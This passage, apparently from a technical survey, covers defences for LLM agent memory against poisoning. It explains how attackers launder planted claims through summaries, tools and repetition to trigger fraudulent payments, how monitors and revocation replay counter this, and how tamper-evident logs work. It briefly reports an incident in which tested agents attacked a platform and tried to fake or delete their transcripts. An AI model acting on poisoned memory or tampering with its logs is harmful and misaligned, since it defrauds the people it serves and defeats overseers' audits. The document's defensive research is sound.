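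Asking the model to mention the source in its summary didn't prevent attacks. Of 30 synthetic attacks tested with the model Qwen2.5-3B, 87% succeeded with ordinary summaries and 97% with summaries that mentioned sources. Inferring the source from the text afterwards didn't work either. A permissive version of this check let 98.4% of attacks through, and a strict version blocked every legitimate action.

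Xu and colleagues propose a design that takes an entry's source from the channel it arrived through, confirmations from events in the user interface, and an action's risk from the tool's definition. Before the agent acts, a program compares the action's risk with the authority of the entries it is based on. The program treats an entry without a source as unknown and blocks risky actions based on it. When the researchers removed the source from 20% of entries, no attack succeeded, but the share of confirmed legitimate actions that went through fell from 100% to 81.4%. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The harness should therefore save an entry and its labels in a single operation, and no agent account should be able to write the labels.

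### Three ways to hide an untrusted source

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck's paper from June 2026, describes three ways for an attacker to launder a claim, meaning to hide its untrusted source without changing what it says:

- **Summaries.** The agent restates the claim in its own words, and the result looks like its own note. Entry 6 is an example.
- **Trusted tools.** The agent passes the claim to a trusted tool, which repeats it in its reply. For example, an internal tool that formats account numbers would return the attacker's number under the tool's name.
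- **Repetition.** The attacker plants the same claim several times, perhaps in emails from different addresses, so that the copies seem to confirm one another.

Louck's defence, TMA-NM, assigns each entry its authority when the harness writes it. Text from outside can't justify any consequential action, such as a payment. The agent's own notes can inform an answer, while messages from the user and results from trusted tools can justify an action.

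Anything based on outside text keeps the lowest authority, however often a model rewrites it. For tools, the monitor (the program that enforces the scheme) checks only the inputs, and marks the output as untrusted if any input is untrusted. The monitor therefore doesn't need to examine how the tool works, but it will sometimes mark a good result as untrusted.

Xu and colleagues apply inheritance to each claim separately instead of to the whole summary. If entry 6 also mentions that the agent paid the first invoice, that claim can inherit the standing of the payment system's reply in entry 4, while the claim about the new account inherits the standing of the email. This preserves more useful information, but the software has to track which source supports which claim. Storing one claim per note would make this easier.

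TMA-NM allows an untrusted value to justify an action only if at least two independent trusted parties confirm the value or the user authorizes that particular action. To count as independent, the parties must have different cryptographic identities, belong to different administrative domains and get their data from different sources. The user's authorization works once and covers one combination of tool, value and amount, so the agent can't switch the account number after the user has approved a payment.

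### Applying the rule to entries 5 and 6

Suppose the agent has drafted a payment to the account in its summary. The monitor then takes these steps:

1. It reads the account number from the payment request.
2. It looks for untrusted entries behind that number and finds entries 5 and 6.
3. It looks for independent trusted parties that confirm the number. The supplier register still contains the old account, so it finds none.
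4. It looks for a user's authorization of this exact payment. It finds none, so it blocks the payment and asks for confirmation.

The log still contains the email, and the agent can mention it to the finance staff. If S has changed banks, a staff member can confirm this by phone and update the register. If the bank also confirms that the new account belongs to S, two independent parties have confirmed the account number and the payment can go ahead.

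The register would add no independent evidence if the staff member had copied the number from the email. The monitor might not detect this, because the new number would be in a trusted register, so the phone call is still necessary. A person's approval also adds no independent evidence if they see only the agent's summary. Xu and colleagues' guarantee does not cover genuine confirmations obtained by deception. The confirmation screen should at least show the original email and its sender.

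The monitor doesn't have to check the account number if the payment tool takes it from the register, as suggested earlier. The rule is more useful for values that have no register, such as the address the agent sends a document to.

### What the proofs cover

Louck writes D(x) for the authority that a defence D gives to entry x, with three levels: untrusted, agent and trusted. A defence is malleable if an attacker can raise this authority by laundering. That is, for some entry x and some laundering step τ,

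D(τ(x)) > D(x)

To test whether a defence is malleable, Louck modelled the agent's memory in TLA+, a language for describing systems as states and transitions. A program then checked every state the model could reach. The model had three memory slots and at most two sessions, and it required two independent parties.

The program found a successful three-step attack on a defence that judges entries by their content or by links derived from that content. The steps are to write an untrusted entry, paraphrase it and act on it. The program also found a violation when the system did not record each entry's origin as the entry was written. All 3,270 reachable states were safe under the full scheme.

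Checking a small model could miss an attack that needs more entries or sessions than the model includes. Louck therefore had the program verify that no single step can lead from a state that meets certain safety conditions to one that violates them. The argument that this holds for any number of entries and sessions was written by hand, and the program did not check it.

The proofs assume that the harness labels each channel correctly and that the confirming parties are independent. They also don't show that the monitor can tell which entry the model took a value from. The monitor allows an action unless it traces the value to an untrusted entry, so a missed connection in step 2 above would let the payment through without an extra confirmation.

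### How the scheme performed in tests

Louck compared TMA-NM with other types of defence on eight models from six companies, none newer than 2025. The last column of the table gives the share of legitimate actions that ran automatically, out of those with an untrusted source and no confirmation. A low figure means the system asked a person instead.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Unconfirmed actions that ran |
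|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Links to source entries | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Tracking within one session only | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every defence allowed all the legitimate actions that had enough confirmation. In another test with Mem0, a commercial memory system that rewrites what it stores, half the attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with TMA-NM. The agent carried out 95 of 96 legitimate actions in both cases.

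The zero attack success rates mainly confirm that the software follows its rule, because the tests labelled the attacker's entries as untrusted and the scheme blocks actions based on untrusted entries. The tests in which Louck removed or broke part of the scheme are more informative. Without the option of independent confirmation, attacks still failed, but task success fell from 96% to 77%. Compromising one trusted party did not help the attacker, but when two independent ones were compromised, 67% of attacks succeeded. Requiring three confirmations brought this back to zero.

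Louck also built the competing defences. The one that links entries to their source entries follows *MemLineage* (2026), which reports no wrongly blocked actions in its own tests of legitimate work. Louck's version trusts entries of unclear origin. A stricter setting stopped the attacks that used summaries, but it blocked every legitimate action of unclear origin and still let through 74% of the attacks that used trusted tools.

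The results of Xu and colleagues have a similar weakness. No attack succeeded against their full design, but its rules largely ensure this if the labels are correct. On the AgentDojo tasks with memories from Qwen2.5-14B, confirmed legitimate actions succeeded in 4.2% of cases without a defence and 100% with the full design. A check that only blocks actions can't improve legitimate work this much. The full design also used differently written memories, which could explain the gain.

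### Promotion into typed memory

TMA-NM applies its check at the moment the agent acts. A company can also limit which claims enter the memory that the harness loads automatically. Zha and Wang (2026) propose this in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* as part of a defence against messages that make an agent store them and pass them on to other agents.

Their system has two stores. Summaries, tool outputs and outside text go into a candidate store, which the harness doesn't load automatically. A candidate c moves to trusted memory only if it passes five tests:

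Promote(c) = Schema(c) ∧ SourceAllowed(c) ∧ ScopeAllowed(c) ∧ (Auth(c) ≤ Aₘₐₓ) ∧ (TTL(c) ≤ Tₘₐₓ)

A candidate entry must fit a predefined type of record, come from a permitted source and apply to a permitted subject, such as one supplier. Its authority (Auth) and lifetime (TTL) must not exceed fixed limits. The model can propose candidates, but a program outside the model applies these tests. Instructions for the future, tool permissions and rules about outside communication have no permitted type, so they fail.

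In the payment example, the log could serve as the candidate store. The company's rules might lead to these decisions:

| Candidate | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| S sends its invoices as PDF files | Promote for a year | Permitted type, little harm if wrong |
| S has a new bank account | Reject | Account numbers belong in the register |
| Send a copy of every payment notice to this address | Reject | Rule about outside communication |
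| S closes its office in August, according to an unknown sender | Keep as a candidate | Source not permitted for this type |

When the harness loads a promoted record, it shows the model only fixed fields, such as "invoice format: PDF". The attacker's original wording stays in the log.

Zha and Wang also restrict the agent after it reads untrusted text. It can still summarize, classify and analyse, but the harness blocks risky actions or requires approval for them until the agent starts with a fresh context or the text passes an outside check. A payment agent reads outside text in every invoice, so every payment could need approval. To avoid that, one session could read the invoice and extract the amount and invoice number into fixed fields. A program could then check the fields against the purchase order before a fresh session makes the payment.

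This defence requires the harness to control every risky action and every route by which stored text reaches the model. The labels must also persist between sessions. Zha and Wang tried it on one agent framework and report that it stopped all their attacks without disrupting ordinary work. They give no figures for the delay it adds or the useful notes it rejects.

They deliberately trade away free-form memory. The loss may be smaller than it seems, since free-form lessons often made agents perform worse in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues described earlier.

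### What SMSR guarantees

When there is no register or second party to consult about a question, the company could use the statistical part of SMSR, which limits the influence of a few false entries with valid tags. The harness retrieves the 20 most relevant entries with valid tags, draws five random samples of five entries each, and has the agent answer once from each sample. A second model classifies each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the harness returns one of the answers in the most common class.

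The certificate is an upper limit on the probability that the malicious verdict wins. If t of the m retrieved entries are false, the probability that a sample of k entries contains none of them is

p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one false entry among 20 and samples of five, p is 0.75, so each sample has a 25% chance of containing the false entry. The probability that at least three of the five samples contain it is 10.4%. The certificate assumes the worst case, in which the agent gives a malicious answer whenever it sees a false entry.

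| Entries retrieved | False entries | Upper limit | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 2 | 40.2% | Not tested |
| 20 | 3 | 68.4% | Not tested |
| 11 | 1 | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 13 | 3 | 94.5% | 92.7% |

Without this part of the defence, 93% to 100% of such attacks succeeded. When an attacker planted the claims through ordinary conversation instead, SMSR reduced the success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of false entries grows. To keep the limit near 10%, the harness must retrieve about 19 entries for every false one it expects, so the company must also cap how many entries one user can add.

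The judge is another weak point. Each test question came with a correct answer and the attacker's answer, but a company usually has neither for a real question. If the judge had the correct answer, the vote would hardly be necessary. The proof also assumes that a malicious verdict needs at least three of the five votes. With three possible verdicts, the vote can split two, two and one, and the proof doesn't cover that tie.

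The same arithmetic applies to a true fact recorded only once. If the answer depends on one of 20 entries, that entry has only a 10.4% chance of appearing in at least three samples. SMSR therefore works much better for facts that several entries support, such as a long-standing company policy, than for facts recorded only once, such as a new supplier's delivery terms.

Sharma reports that correct answers to harmless questions fell only from 90% to 85%. But the store in this test held ten legitimate entries, and each sample contained half of them. The 80 trials were spread over four configurations, so the drop amounts to one question in twenty.

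Each question also requires ten model calls instead of one. A-MemGuard, a simpler defence without a certificate, allowed 3.8% of attacks in the same test. It compares the model's answers with and without memory, and uses the one without memory if they differ. The questions were about an invented company's policies, which the model couldn't know without memory, so the check would probably have rejected many true memories too.

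### Harmless entries that combine into a harmful one

An attacker can also spread a false claim across several plausible entries, as in the MemPoison tests. If one entry contains the complete new account number, TMA-NM can still connect the payment to that entry and block the payment.

Suppose instead that one email contains the first half of the number and another contains the second half. The model joins them in its reasoning, and the monitor finds no entry with the complete number. Louck acknowledges this gap. TMA-NM catches the combination if the pieces pass through a tool whose inputs it tracks, but not if the model assembles them itself. The proposed remedy, which Louck leaves to future work, is to attach an unforgeable label to each value and carry it through every step.

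The design by Xu and colleagues handles this case more cautiously. If it can't match a value to a particular entry, it treats every retrieved entry as a possible source and applies the lowest authority among them, so a single outside email is enough to block the payment. The contamination rule by Zha and Wang has a similar effect because it applies to the whole session, whether or not the number can be traced. Both approaches require more confirmations.

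Their typed memory tests each candidate separately, so it is more vulnerable to promoted records that are acceptable individually but could mislead the agent together. The limit on authority restricts the damage, provided that the harness doesn't let the agent make a payment based on these records alone.

SMSR's random sampling happens to separate the pieces of an attack that is split across several entries. If an attack needs three particular entries out of 20, all three appear in a sample of five less than 1% of the time. The certificate doesn't reflect this because it is calculated as if any one false entry were enough for the attack to succeed. The attacker could plant several copies of each piece to improve the odds. Sampling also separates true entries, so the agent would have trouble answering a question that depends on three of them.

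None of these rules fully covers harm that builds up through small actions. For example, an agent might answer a series of harmless-looking enquiries that together reveal a confidential price. Xu and colleagues say their tests don't fully cover such chains, and suggest limiting how often an agent can act and checking several actions together.

Planted entries can also change which true entries the agent sees. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studies memories that use stored links between records to choose what to retrieve. In these memories, one writer's links can alter the selection of another writer's genuine records. Filtering the results by source can't restore a record that the search never selected, and in one setting a filter that also removed nearby records did worse than no defence. The paper's remedy is to count a writer's links only where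 they touch that writer's own records. In a test with two writers, this did not reduce the number of relevant records found.

### How many true facts the rules hold back

A defence can prevent every attack by making the memory useless. *The Price of Safety* (2026) measured how four defences affected accuracy when nobody was attacking. None caused a detectable loss, though the tests could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. The provenance check never blocked anything. A defence that reranked memories dropped 2.2% of those it examined, which affected 14.9% of questions. The researchers checked 50 of the dropped memories by hand and found that only two should have been dropped.

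What the agent loses by excluding untrusted entries depends on what they contain. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), excluding them looked like a good defence when they held only disposable content, but not when they also held useful facts. Another approach, adding a bonus to each entry's search score based on how trusted its source was, did not perform statistically better than no defence. A false entry that closely matches the question can still rank highly despite a lower bonus.

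It is usually better to let the agent read an untrusted fact but not act on it. In 200 tests by Xu and colleagues, the agent could recall facts, continue a workflow, reuse preferences and carry out confirmed actions without extra approval. In another 50 tests, the necessary confirmation was missing, and the agent needed only one approval to proceed.

A confirmation also helps only if the system retrieves it. When the researchers added 20 distracting memories and retrieved only ten entries, the right confirmation appeared in 79.4% of legitimate cases, and the system blocked the rest. Retrieving 20 entries raised the figure to 99.0%. For payments, the harness could look up confirmations by supplier and account number instead of searching for similar text.

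Under TMA-NM, a person must take the time to approve an action based on a true but unconfirmed fact. If the requirement rises from two independent parties to three, actions with only two confirmations also need a person's approval. Louck recommends requiring two for routine, reversible actions and setting stricter requirements for large payments. How often a company would have two independent sources for a routine action is unknown.

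TMA-NM doesn't stop an untrusted fact from influencing the agent's answers. If a colleague asks which account S uses, the agent may give the number from its summary, and the colleague may enter it in the register. The harness should therefore show the source next to the answer, so the colleague can see that the number came from an unverified email.

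## Removing a bad entry and everything derived from it

In the payment example, a colleague in finance revokes the false email (entry 5) after a phone call to supplier S. But the false account number is also in the agent's summary (entry 6) and in the payment draft (entry 7), so the harness has to work out what the agent's memory would contain if entry 5 had never been added.

### Replaying the log without the bad entries

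*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes agents whose append-only log is the source of truth. Software computes the current state by applying the log's entries in order, which is called replay. In *L3M*, what the model sees is likewise a function of the log alone. A harness built this way can correct the agent's memory by replaying the log and skipping invalid entries:

```
revoked = empty set
for each entry, newest to oldest:
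    if it is an authorized revocation and is not in revoked:
        add the entry it names to revoked

invalid = empty set
for each entry, oldest to newest:
    if it is in revoked, or any of its sources is in invalid:
        add it to invalid

memory = last snapshot before the first entry whose status changed
for each entry after that snapshot, oldest to newest:
    if it is not in invalid:
        apply it to memory
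```

The first loop runs backwards so that a person can cancel a mistaken revocation by revoking it. Only authorized revocations count, because an attacker could otherwise get the agent to revoke a correct entry. The second loop needs only one pass because an entry can only list earlier entries as its sources. *PROJECTMEM* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, enforces the same order when one entry replaces another by requiring the new entry to refer to one that already exists.

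A snapshot is a saved copy of the memory as it stood after a particular entry. Without snapshots, the harness would have to replay everything since the agent's first day. Snapshots taken after entry 5 may contain the false account number, so the harness deletes them and saves a new one when it finishes.

Suppose the harness saved a snapshot after entry 4. The first loop finds that entry 8 revokes entry 5. The second loop marks entry 5 as invalid. It then marks entry 6, which lists entries 1 to 5 as its sources, and entry 7, which lists entry 6. The new memory consists of the snapshot and the revocation in entry 8.

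The summary also contained true information, such as the payment of the first invoice. The harness has the model write a new summary from entries 1 to 4 and appends it as entry 9. The agent can then draft the payment again with the account number from the register.

The harness should withdraw the old summary and draft before rebuilding anything. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) make this the first step of their repair method in *MEMOREPAIR*. When they left it out, all the affected items stayed available to the agent during the repair. Their tests also suggest that a revocation should include the correct value if someone knows it. On one benchmark, a full repair attempt rebuilt 48.8% of the candidate items when a corrected source was available, and 24.6% when the source was deleted.

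Software can replay a tool call by reusing the recorded result or by making the call again, as *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026) points out. Here the harness must reuse the recorded result, because calling the payment tool again would pay the first invoice twice. It should also reuse the text of valid notes.

A crash can leave the memory out of date even though the log is correct. *PROJECTMEM* updates its log and its summary in separate steps, so a crash between the two steps leaves the old summary in place until the next write or a manual rebuild. To detect this, the harness can store the number of the last applied entry with the memory and compare it with the number of the last entry in the log before each session.

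### Recording what each note depends on

The replay removes entries 6 and 7 only if their lists of sources are complete. If the summary did not list the email, both entries would stay valid, and the agent could still pay the thief.

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) compares two ways of listing the sources of each note a model writes. One counts everything in the model's context as a source. The other counts only the three items most similar to the new note. The first is safer because it doesn't depend on guessing which text influenced the model, but it invalidates many notes that never used the bad entry.

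How many notes fall depends mainly on how much text the model read for each one. If a note draws on f messages, directly or through earlier notes, and a random share p of all messages becomes invalid, the probability that the note survives is about

(1 − p)^f

If 1% of messages are invalid, a note based on four messages has a 96% chance of being unaffected, and a note based on 180 has a 16% chance. In a test with ten long conversations, Ameur and colleagues removed 1% of the messages. This eliminated 73.0% of the notes when the model summarized whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, but 3.8% when it wrote notes from four messages at a time. Notes based on a few messages therefore take much less work to correct.

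Even small gaps in the records can leave affected items in use after a repair. When Zhao and colleagues deleted 1% of the recorded links between items, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use. When they deleted 5%, 61.8% did. Six existing memory systems they tested, which do not withdraw derived items, left between 69.8% and 94.3% of affected items in use.

Software can try to reconstruct missing links. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) presents a system that looks for dependencies in the interaction history and tests whether later statements rely on earlier ones. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agent memory, warns that summarizing can destroy the information needed to trace those dependencies. For example, a search of the log for the false account number would find exact copies but miss a note that says only "use S's new account".

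An entry that depends on a revoked one may still be true. *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (2026) therefore treats a dependency as a reason to review an entry, not as proof that it is wrong. The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps an affected entry if it also has independent support. It requires only one good source and doesn't check whether that source supports the whole entry. In the payment example, it would probably keep the false summary, because the summary also draws on the register and the first invoice. For payments, the harness should withdraw the whole summary or check each claim separately.

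In 150 constructed failures, this method corrected the agent's answer in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% when a model judged what to repair. It kept all the harmless memories and used 41.8% fewer model calls. But the error returned in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the model's broader repairs.

### Restoring the whole memory instead

A simpler remedy is to restore the memory to its state before entry 5. This removes every trace of the email from the memory, including traces nobody recorded, but also everything the agent has learned since. If the agent adds 5,000 entries a day and three weeks pass before the phone call, the restored memory lacks 105,000 entries, nearly all of them unrelated to S. The agent might also pay invoices twice unless it checks their status in the payment system.

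If nobody recorded the sources of the notes but the log shows which entries the model wrote, the company still has a better option. The harness can keep all the outside records except entry 5, discard every note the model has written since entry 5, and have the model write new ones.

| Method | What it needs | What happens to entries 6 and 7 | Effect on good entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide entry 5 only | A revocation | They stay in use | None |
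| Replay with recorded sources | Complete lists of sources | They fall | Some notes need rewriting |
| Rewrite all notes since entry 5 | Labels for model-written entries | They fall | Every note since then needs rewriting |
| Restore the earlier memory | A snapshot | They fall | Everything since then is missing |

Replaying the log to rewrite all the notes can take many model calls, and it misses false claims that returned to the log in a tool's reply. Restoring an old snapshot is most useful as a temporary measure, because it gives the agent a clean memory while the replay runs. Entries added after the snapshot are still in the log, so the harness can add them back later.

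### What replay cannot undo

If the payment to the false account had gone out before the phone call, replay would correct the agent's memory but wouldn't bring the money back. As Wang, Yu and colleagues note, actions like this need a compensating one, such as asking the bank to recall the payment.

The agent's memory must also keep a record of the payment. The payment system's reply is accurate even though a false email led to the payment. If the entry for the reply listed the draft as a source, the replay would skip that entry, and the agent would have no record that the money was sent. An entry's list of sources should therefore show where its content came from, not what caused the event.

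The replay also leaves the reference store unchanged, so if a colleague had copied the false account number into the supplier register, it would still be there. After a revocation, the harness should give a person a list of the payments, emails and proposed register changes that relied on invalid entries. Other agents that read those entries need the same correction in their own memories.

### Revoked records that still reach the agent

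Many memory systems keep an outdated record and mark it as invalid. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether such marks stop an agent from acting on the record. They examined five systems: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee.

Each of the researchers' nine scenarios paired a revoked policy that allowed a harmful action with a current one that prohibited it. One revoked policy said that agents could send personal data to outside vendors. The researchers put both policies into memory, asked an ordinary question about the subject, and had the agent choose between a safe and an unsafe action. The agent saw only the text of the records, without their dates or status. They ran every scenario ten times with each of nine models.

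The systems failed in three ways. Given plain text in which a new policy replaced an old one, cognee, langmem and mem0 recorded no revocation in any of the nine scenarios. Zep recorded some revocations but didn't show them to the application. Graphiti recorded and showed them, but its ordinary search still returned the revoked policy. Mem0 also returned it when the researchers wrote the revocation mark themselves and changed a setting that normally hides expired records.

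In those configurations of Graphiti and mem0, the search returned the revoked policy in every scenario and ranked it above the current one. The table shows how often the agents then took the unsafe action:

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Telling the model to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Checking the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| Excluding revoked records from the search | 0% |

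The 43.1% is not an average for all five products. With mem0's normal setting, the same test produced no unsafe actions. The rate also depended on the prompt. Agents took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials in scenarios where the prompt didn't prohibit it, and in 12.9% where it did. Most of the unsafe actions in the latter group came from a single scenario.

Excluding revoked records from search is the right default, but it doesn't remove conclusions drawn from them. In the payment example, it would hide the email but leave the summary. In a further test on Graphiti, Shen and colleagues took runs in which an agent had acted on the revoked policy and saved its decision as a new record. A second agent, whose search excluded revoked records, still chose the unsafe action in 71.6% of cases, and the rate rose to 83.1% after two more steps. When the decisions went through Graphiti's usual process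 for adding memories, it stored only 12% of them, and the rate of unsafe actions stayed between 7.5% and 12.8%.

A second agent is a poor check on the first if it reads the same memory. When one agent had acted on a revoked policy, a reviewing agent that asked its own question made the same unsafe choice in 96.3% of cases. Excluding revoked records from every agent's search reduced this rate to zero.

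Amazon's AgentCore Memory also keeps outdated records. According to AWS, the service's consolidation process marks them INVALID instead of deleting them, so investigators can reconstruct every change in order. Shen and colleagues did not test this service. A company that uses it should revoke a test record and check that the agent's ordinary searches no longer return it. The company should also check what can cause a record to be marked INVALID, because a false email about a new account might lead the process to invalidate the correct one.

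### Erasing personal data

A payment agent's log contains personal data, such as the names and phone numbers of suppliers' staff. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to have their data erased without undue delay, and Article 16 gives them the right to have it corrected. The right to erasure has exceptions, for instance when another law requires the company to keep a record. Where it applies, revoking an entry is not enough because the text remains readable.

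EU regulators have dealt with a similar conflict over blockchains, which are append-only records copied across many computers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, announced draft guidance in 2025 and advised against storing personal data in a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. It published the final version, *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*, in 2026. According to *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, the final version accepts that correcting data may sometimes require erasing it, because adding a later correction is not always enough. A revocation is a later correction of this kind. A company also controls its own log, so it could hardly argue that deletion is technically impossible.

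One partial answer is to encrypt each entry with its own key and destroy the key when someone requests erasure. This also works for copies the company can't delete, such as log files in locked cloud storage.

| Part of the record | After the key is gone |
|---|---|
| The entry's text, including encrypted backups | Unreadable |
| Its number, time, size and links to other entries | Still visible |
| Hashes computed from the encrypted text | Still verifiable |
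| Summaries and search indexes made from the text | Still readable if they have other keys or none |

The hashes should cover the encrypted text. If they covered the readable text, someone could recover a phone number by hashing every possible number and looking for a match. In a related method, Kodathala's gateway clears an entry's encrypted content but keeps its row in the database, so the chain of hashes stays unbroken.

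The main weakness of deleting an entry is that copies can remain in summaries and indexes. Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in conversations that a model turned into notes. They then tested two ways of removing the original messages, assuming an attacker who later obtained every file and all the remaining encryption keys. The attacker could recover the secret, or at least its subject, in 70 cases after ordinary deletion and in 67 after each message's own key was destroyed. The notes still contained 60 of the secrets word for word.

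Their remedy, Linera, computes the key of each note from the keys of all its sources:

k₆ = H(k₁, k₂, k₃, k₄, k₅, r₆)

Here k₆ is the key of the summary in entry 6, H is a one-way function and r₆ is a secret value for that entry. Once k₅ is gone and can't be recomputed, nobody can compute k₆, or the key of any entry derived from entry 6. The system doesn't have to find these entries or their backups. It encrypts the search index the same way, because an attacker can often recover text from the numbers that represent it.

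With Linera, the attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets. The agent lost many of its notes, as described earlier, but rewriting them from the surviving messages restored its accuracy. Linera doesn't protect a fact that someone repeated in another message, or copies that left the system before the request.

Ordinary deletion can fail even without a break-in. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) deleted a message containing a secret code but left a summary that repeated it. They could then recover the code with a single question in about two thirds of cases. When only the separate parts of a code and a public rule for joining them remained, three models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. Deleting or rebuilding every summary that drew on the message stopped the recovery, but the benchmark had complete records of each summary's sources.

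*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) found that asking an agent to forget something changed nothing in most of the memory systems it tested. A simple search-based memory stored the request as another entry. A company therefore can't rely on users' requests to forget and needs a separate erasure procedure. The procedure must also cover supporting files, since Ameur and colleagues found that mem0 keeps the text of deleted memories in a history file.

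It is also uncertain whether destroying a key counts as erasure under EU law. Slaughter and May criticize the final guidelines for not giving more detail on when encryption or hashing makes data anonymous. The company would also have to show that no copy of the key survives, for example in a backup. It is safer to keep personal details out of the log where possible. The agent's notes can refer to a supplier by number, and the contact person's name and phone number can be kept only in the register, where the finance staff can delete them.

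## Making changes to the log detectable

File permissions and database grants can stop an agent from changing its log, but they can't stop the log's administrators or an intruder who has their passwords. Agents may also look for ways around these controls. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an investigation of a 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete parts of the transcripts.

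Locked cloud storage prevents some changes to finished log files. Cryptography lets an outsider who keeps a value of a few dozen bytes detect changes, though it can't prevent them.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so a hash that matches an earlier one is strong evidence that a file hasn't changed.

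As with the hashes in Hermes's wiki files, whoever edits a log entry could also replace a hash stored with it. In a hash chain, each hash also covers the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the content of entry i, H is the hash function, and ‖ is concatenation. The chain starts from a fixed value h₀. Kodathala's gateway keeps its decision log this way. Each row contains its number, the previous row's hash and its own hash. To verify the log, a program recomputes every hash from the beginning and reports the first row that doesn't match.

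Suppose an insider wants to change the amount in entry 4, the payment to supplier S. What the program finds depends on how thorough the insider is:

| What the insider does | What the program finds |
|---|---|
| Changes the amount | Entry 4 doesn't match its own hash |
| Changes the amount and the hash of entry 4 | Entry 5 contains a different hash for entry 4 |
| Deletes entry 4 | The numbers jump from 3 to 5 |
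| Changes the amount and recomputes all hashes from entry 4 to entry 8 | Nothing |
| Deletes entry 8, the last one | Nothing |

Recomputing five hashes takes far less than a second, so a chain that the insider fully controls offers little protection. Someone else has to hold a log checkpoint, which for the example log would consist of the number of entries (8), the hash h₈ and the company's digital signature. The company signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, so the company can't easily deny later that it issued the checkpoint.

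Suppose an outside auditor holds this checkpoint. If the insider rewrites the chain, the new chain has a different h₈, and if the insider deletes entry 8, there is no h₈ to compare with the checkpoint. The checkpoint remains useful as the log grows, because the auditor computes h₈ before any later hash.

Entries written since the last checkpoint don't have this protection. The auditor also can't tell from a mismatch which entry changed, since the rewritten chain has no break in it. Frequent checkpoints narrow the search. If the checkpoint after entry 3 still matches and the one after entry 6 doesn't, the change is in entries 4 to 6. The company needs an unaltered copy to recover the original text.

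The method also requires everyone to hash exactly the same bytes. Two programs may write the same record with its fields in a different order or with different spacing, and the hashes will differ even though nobody has changed the content. Kodathala's gateway avoids this by sorting the fields and removing unnecessary spaces. Brömme also recommends fixed rules for text encoding, timestamps, redactions and attachments.

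### A hash tree over the eight entries

To check a single entry in a hash chain against a checkpoint, an outsider needs data about every later entry that the checkpoint covers. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, reduces this to a few hashes.

The best-known use of such trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. The standard by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, notes that the same mechanism works for any kind of data. Its tree over the eight example entries looks like this:

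```
                    root
                /          \
           n1-4              n5-8
          /    \            /    \
       n1-2    n3-4      n5-6    n7-8
       /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
      a1  a2  a3  a4    a5  a6  a7  a8
```

The bottom row contains a hash of each entry. Every value above it is a hash of the two values below:

aᵢ = H(0 ‖ eᵢ)

n = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

The marker bytes 0 and 1 distinguish the two kinds of hash, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a log entry. The root depends on every entry, and the company signs it as the checkpoint.

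Suppose S wants to confirm that the log contains entry 5, the email about its supposed new bank account. The company sends S the entry and three hashes: a6, n7-8 and n1-4. S then takes these steps:

1. It computes a5 from the entry.
2. It combines a5 with a6 to get n5-6.
3. It combines n5-6 with n7-8 to get n5-8.
4. It combines n1-4 with n5-8 to get the root, and compares the result with the root in the auditor's checkpoint.

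If the two match, entry 5 was in the log when the company issued the checkpoint. This is called an inclusion proof. S receives a6, the hash of entry 6, but doesn't see any of the other seven entries. Adding a random value to every entry before hashing it keeps S from working out a short entry by guessing, as someone could with a hashed phone number.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log begins with exactly the same entries as a shorter one. For example, the auditor may have a checkpoint with root n1-4 from when the log held four entries. When the log has grown to eight entries, the company needs to send only one hash, n5-8. The auditor combines the two hashes and checks that the result is the root of the eight-entry log. If the company had altered any of the first four entries since then, the check would fail.

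This proof is short because the first four entries form a complete half of the tree. If the checkpoint covered three entries instead, the company would have to send four hashes. According to Laurie and colleagues' standard, a consistency proof for a log of n entries needs at most log₂ n + 1 hashes, with the logarithm rounded up.

An agent that adds 5,000 entries a day reaches a million in 200 days. An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the log adds only one level, so a proof for an entry in a log of a million (just under 2²⁰) needs 20 hashes. The hashes are 32 bytes each, so the proof is 640 bytes, while the log is about 2 GB.

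A company that only checks its own log doesn't need a tree, because an ordinary computer can recompute the whole chain in a few minutes. The tree is worth the extra work when auditors, suppliers or banks need to check individual entries without receiving the rest of the log.

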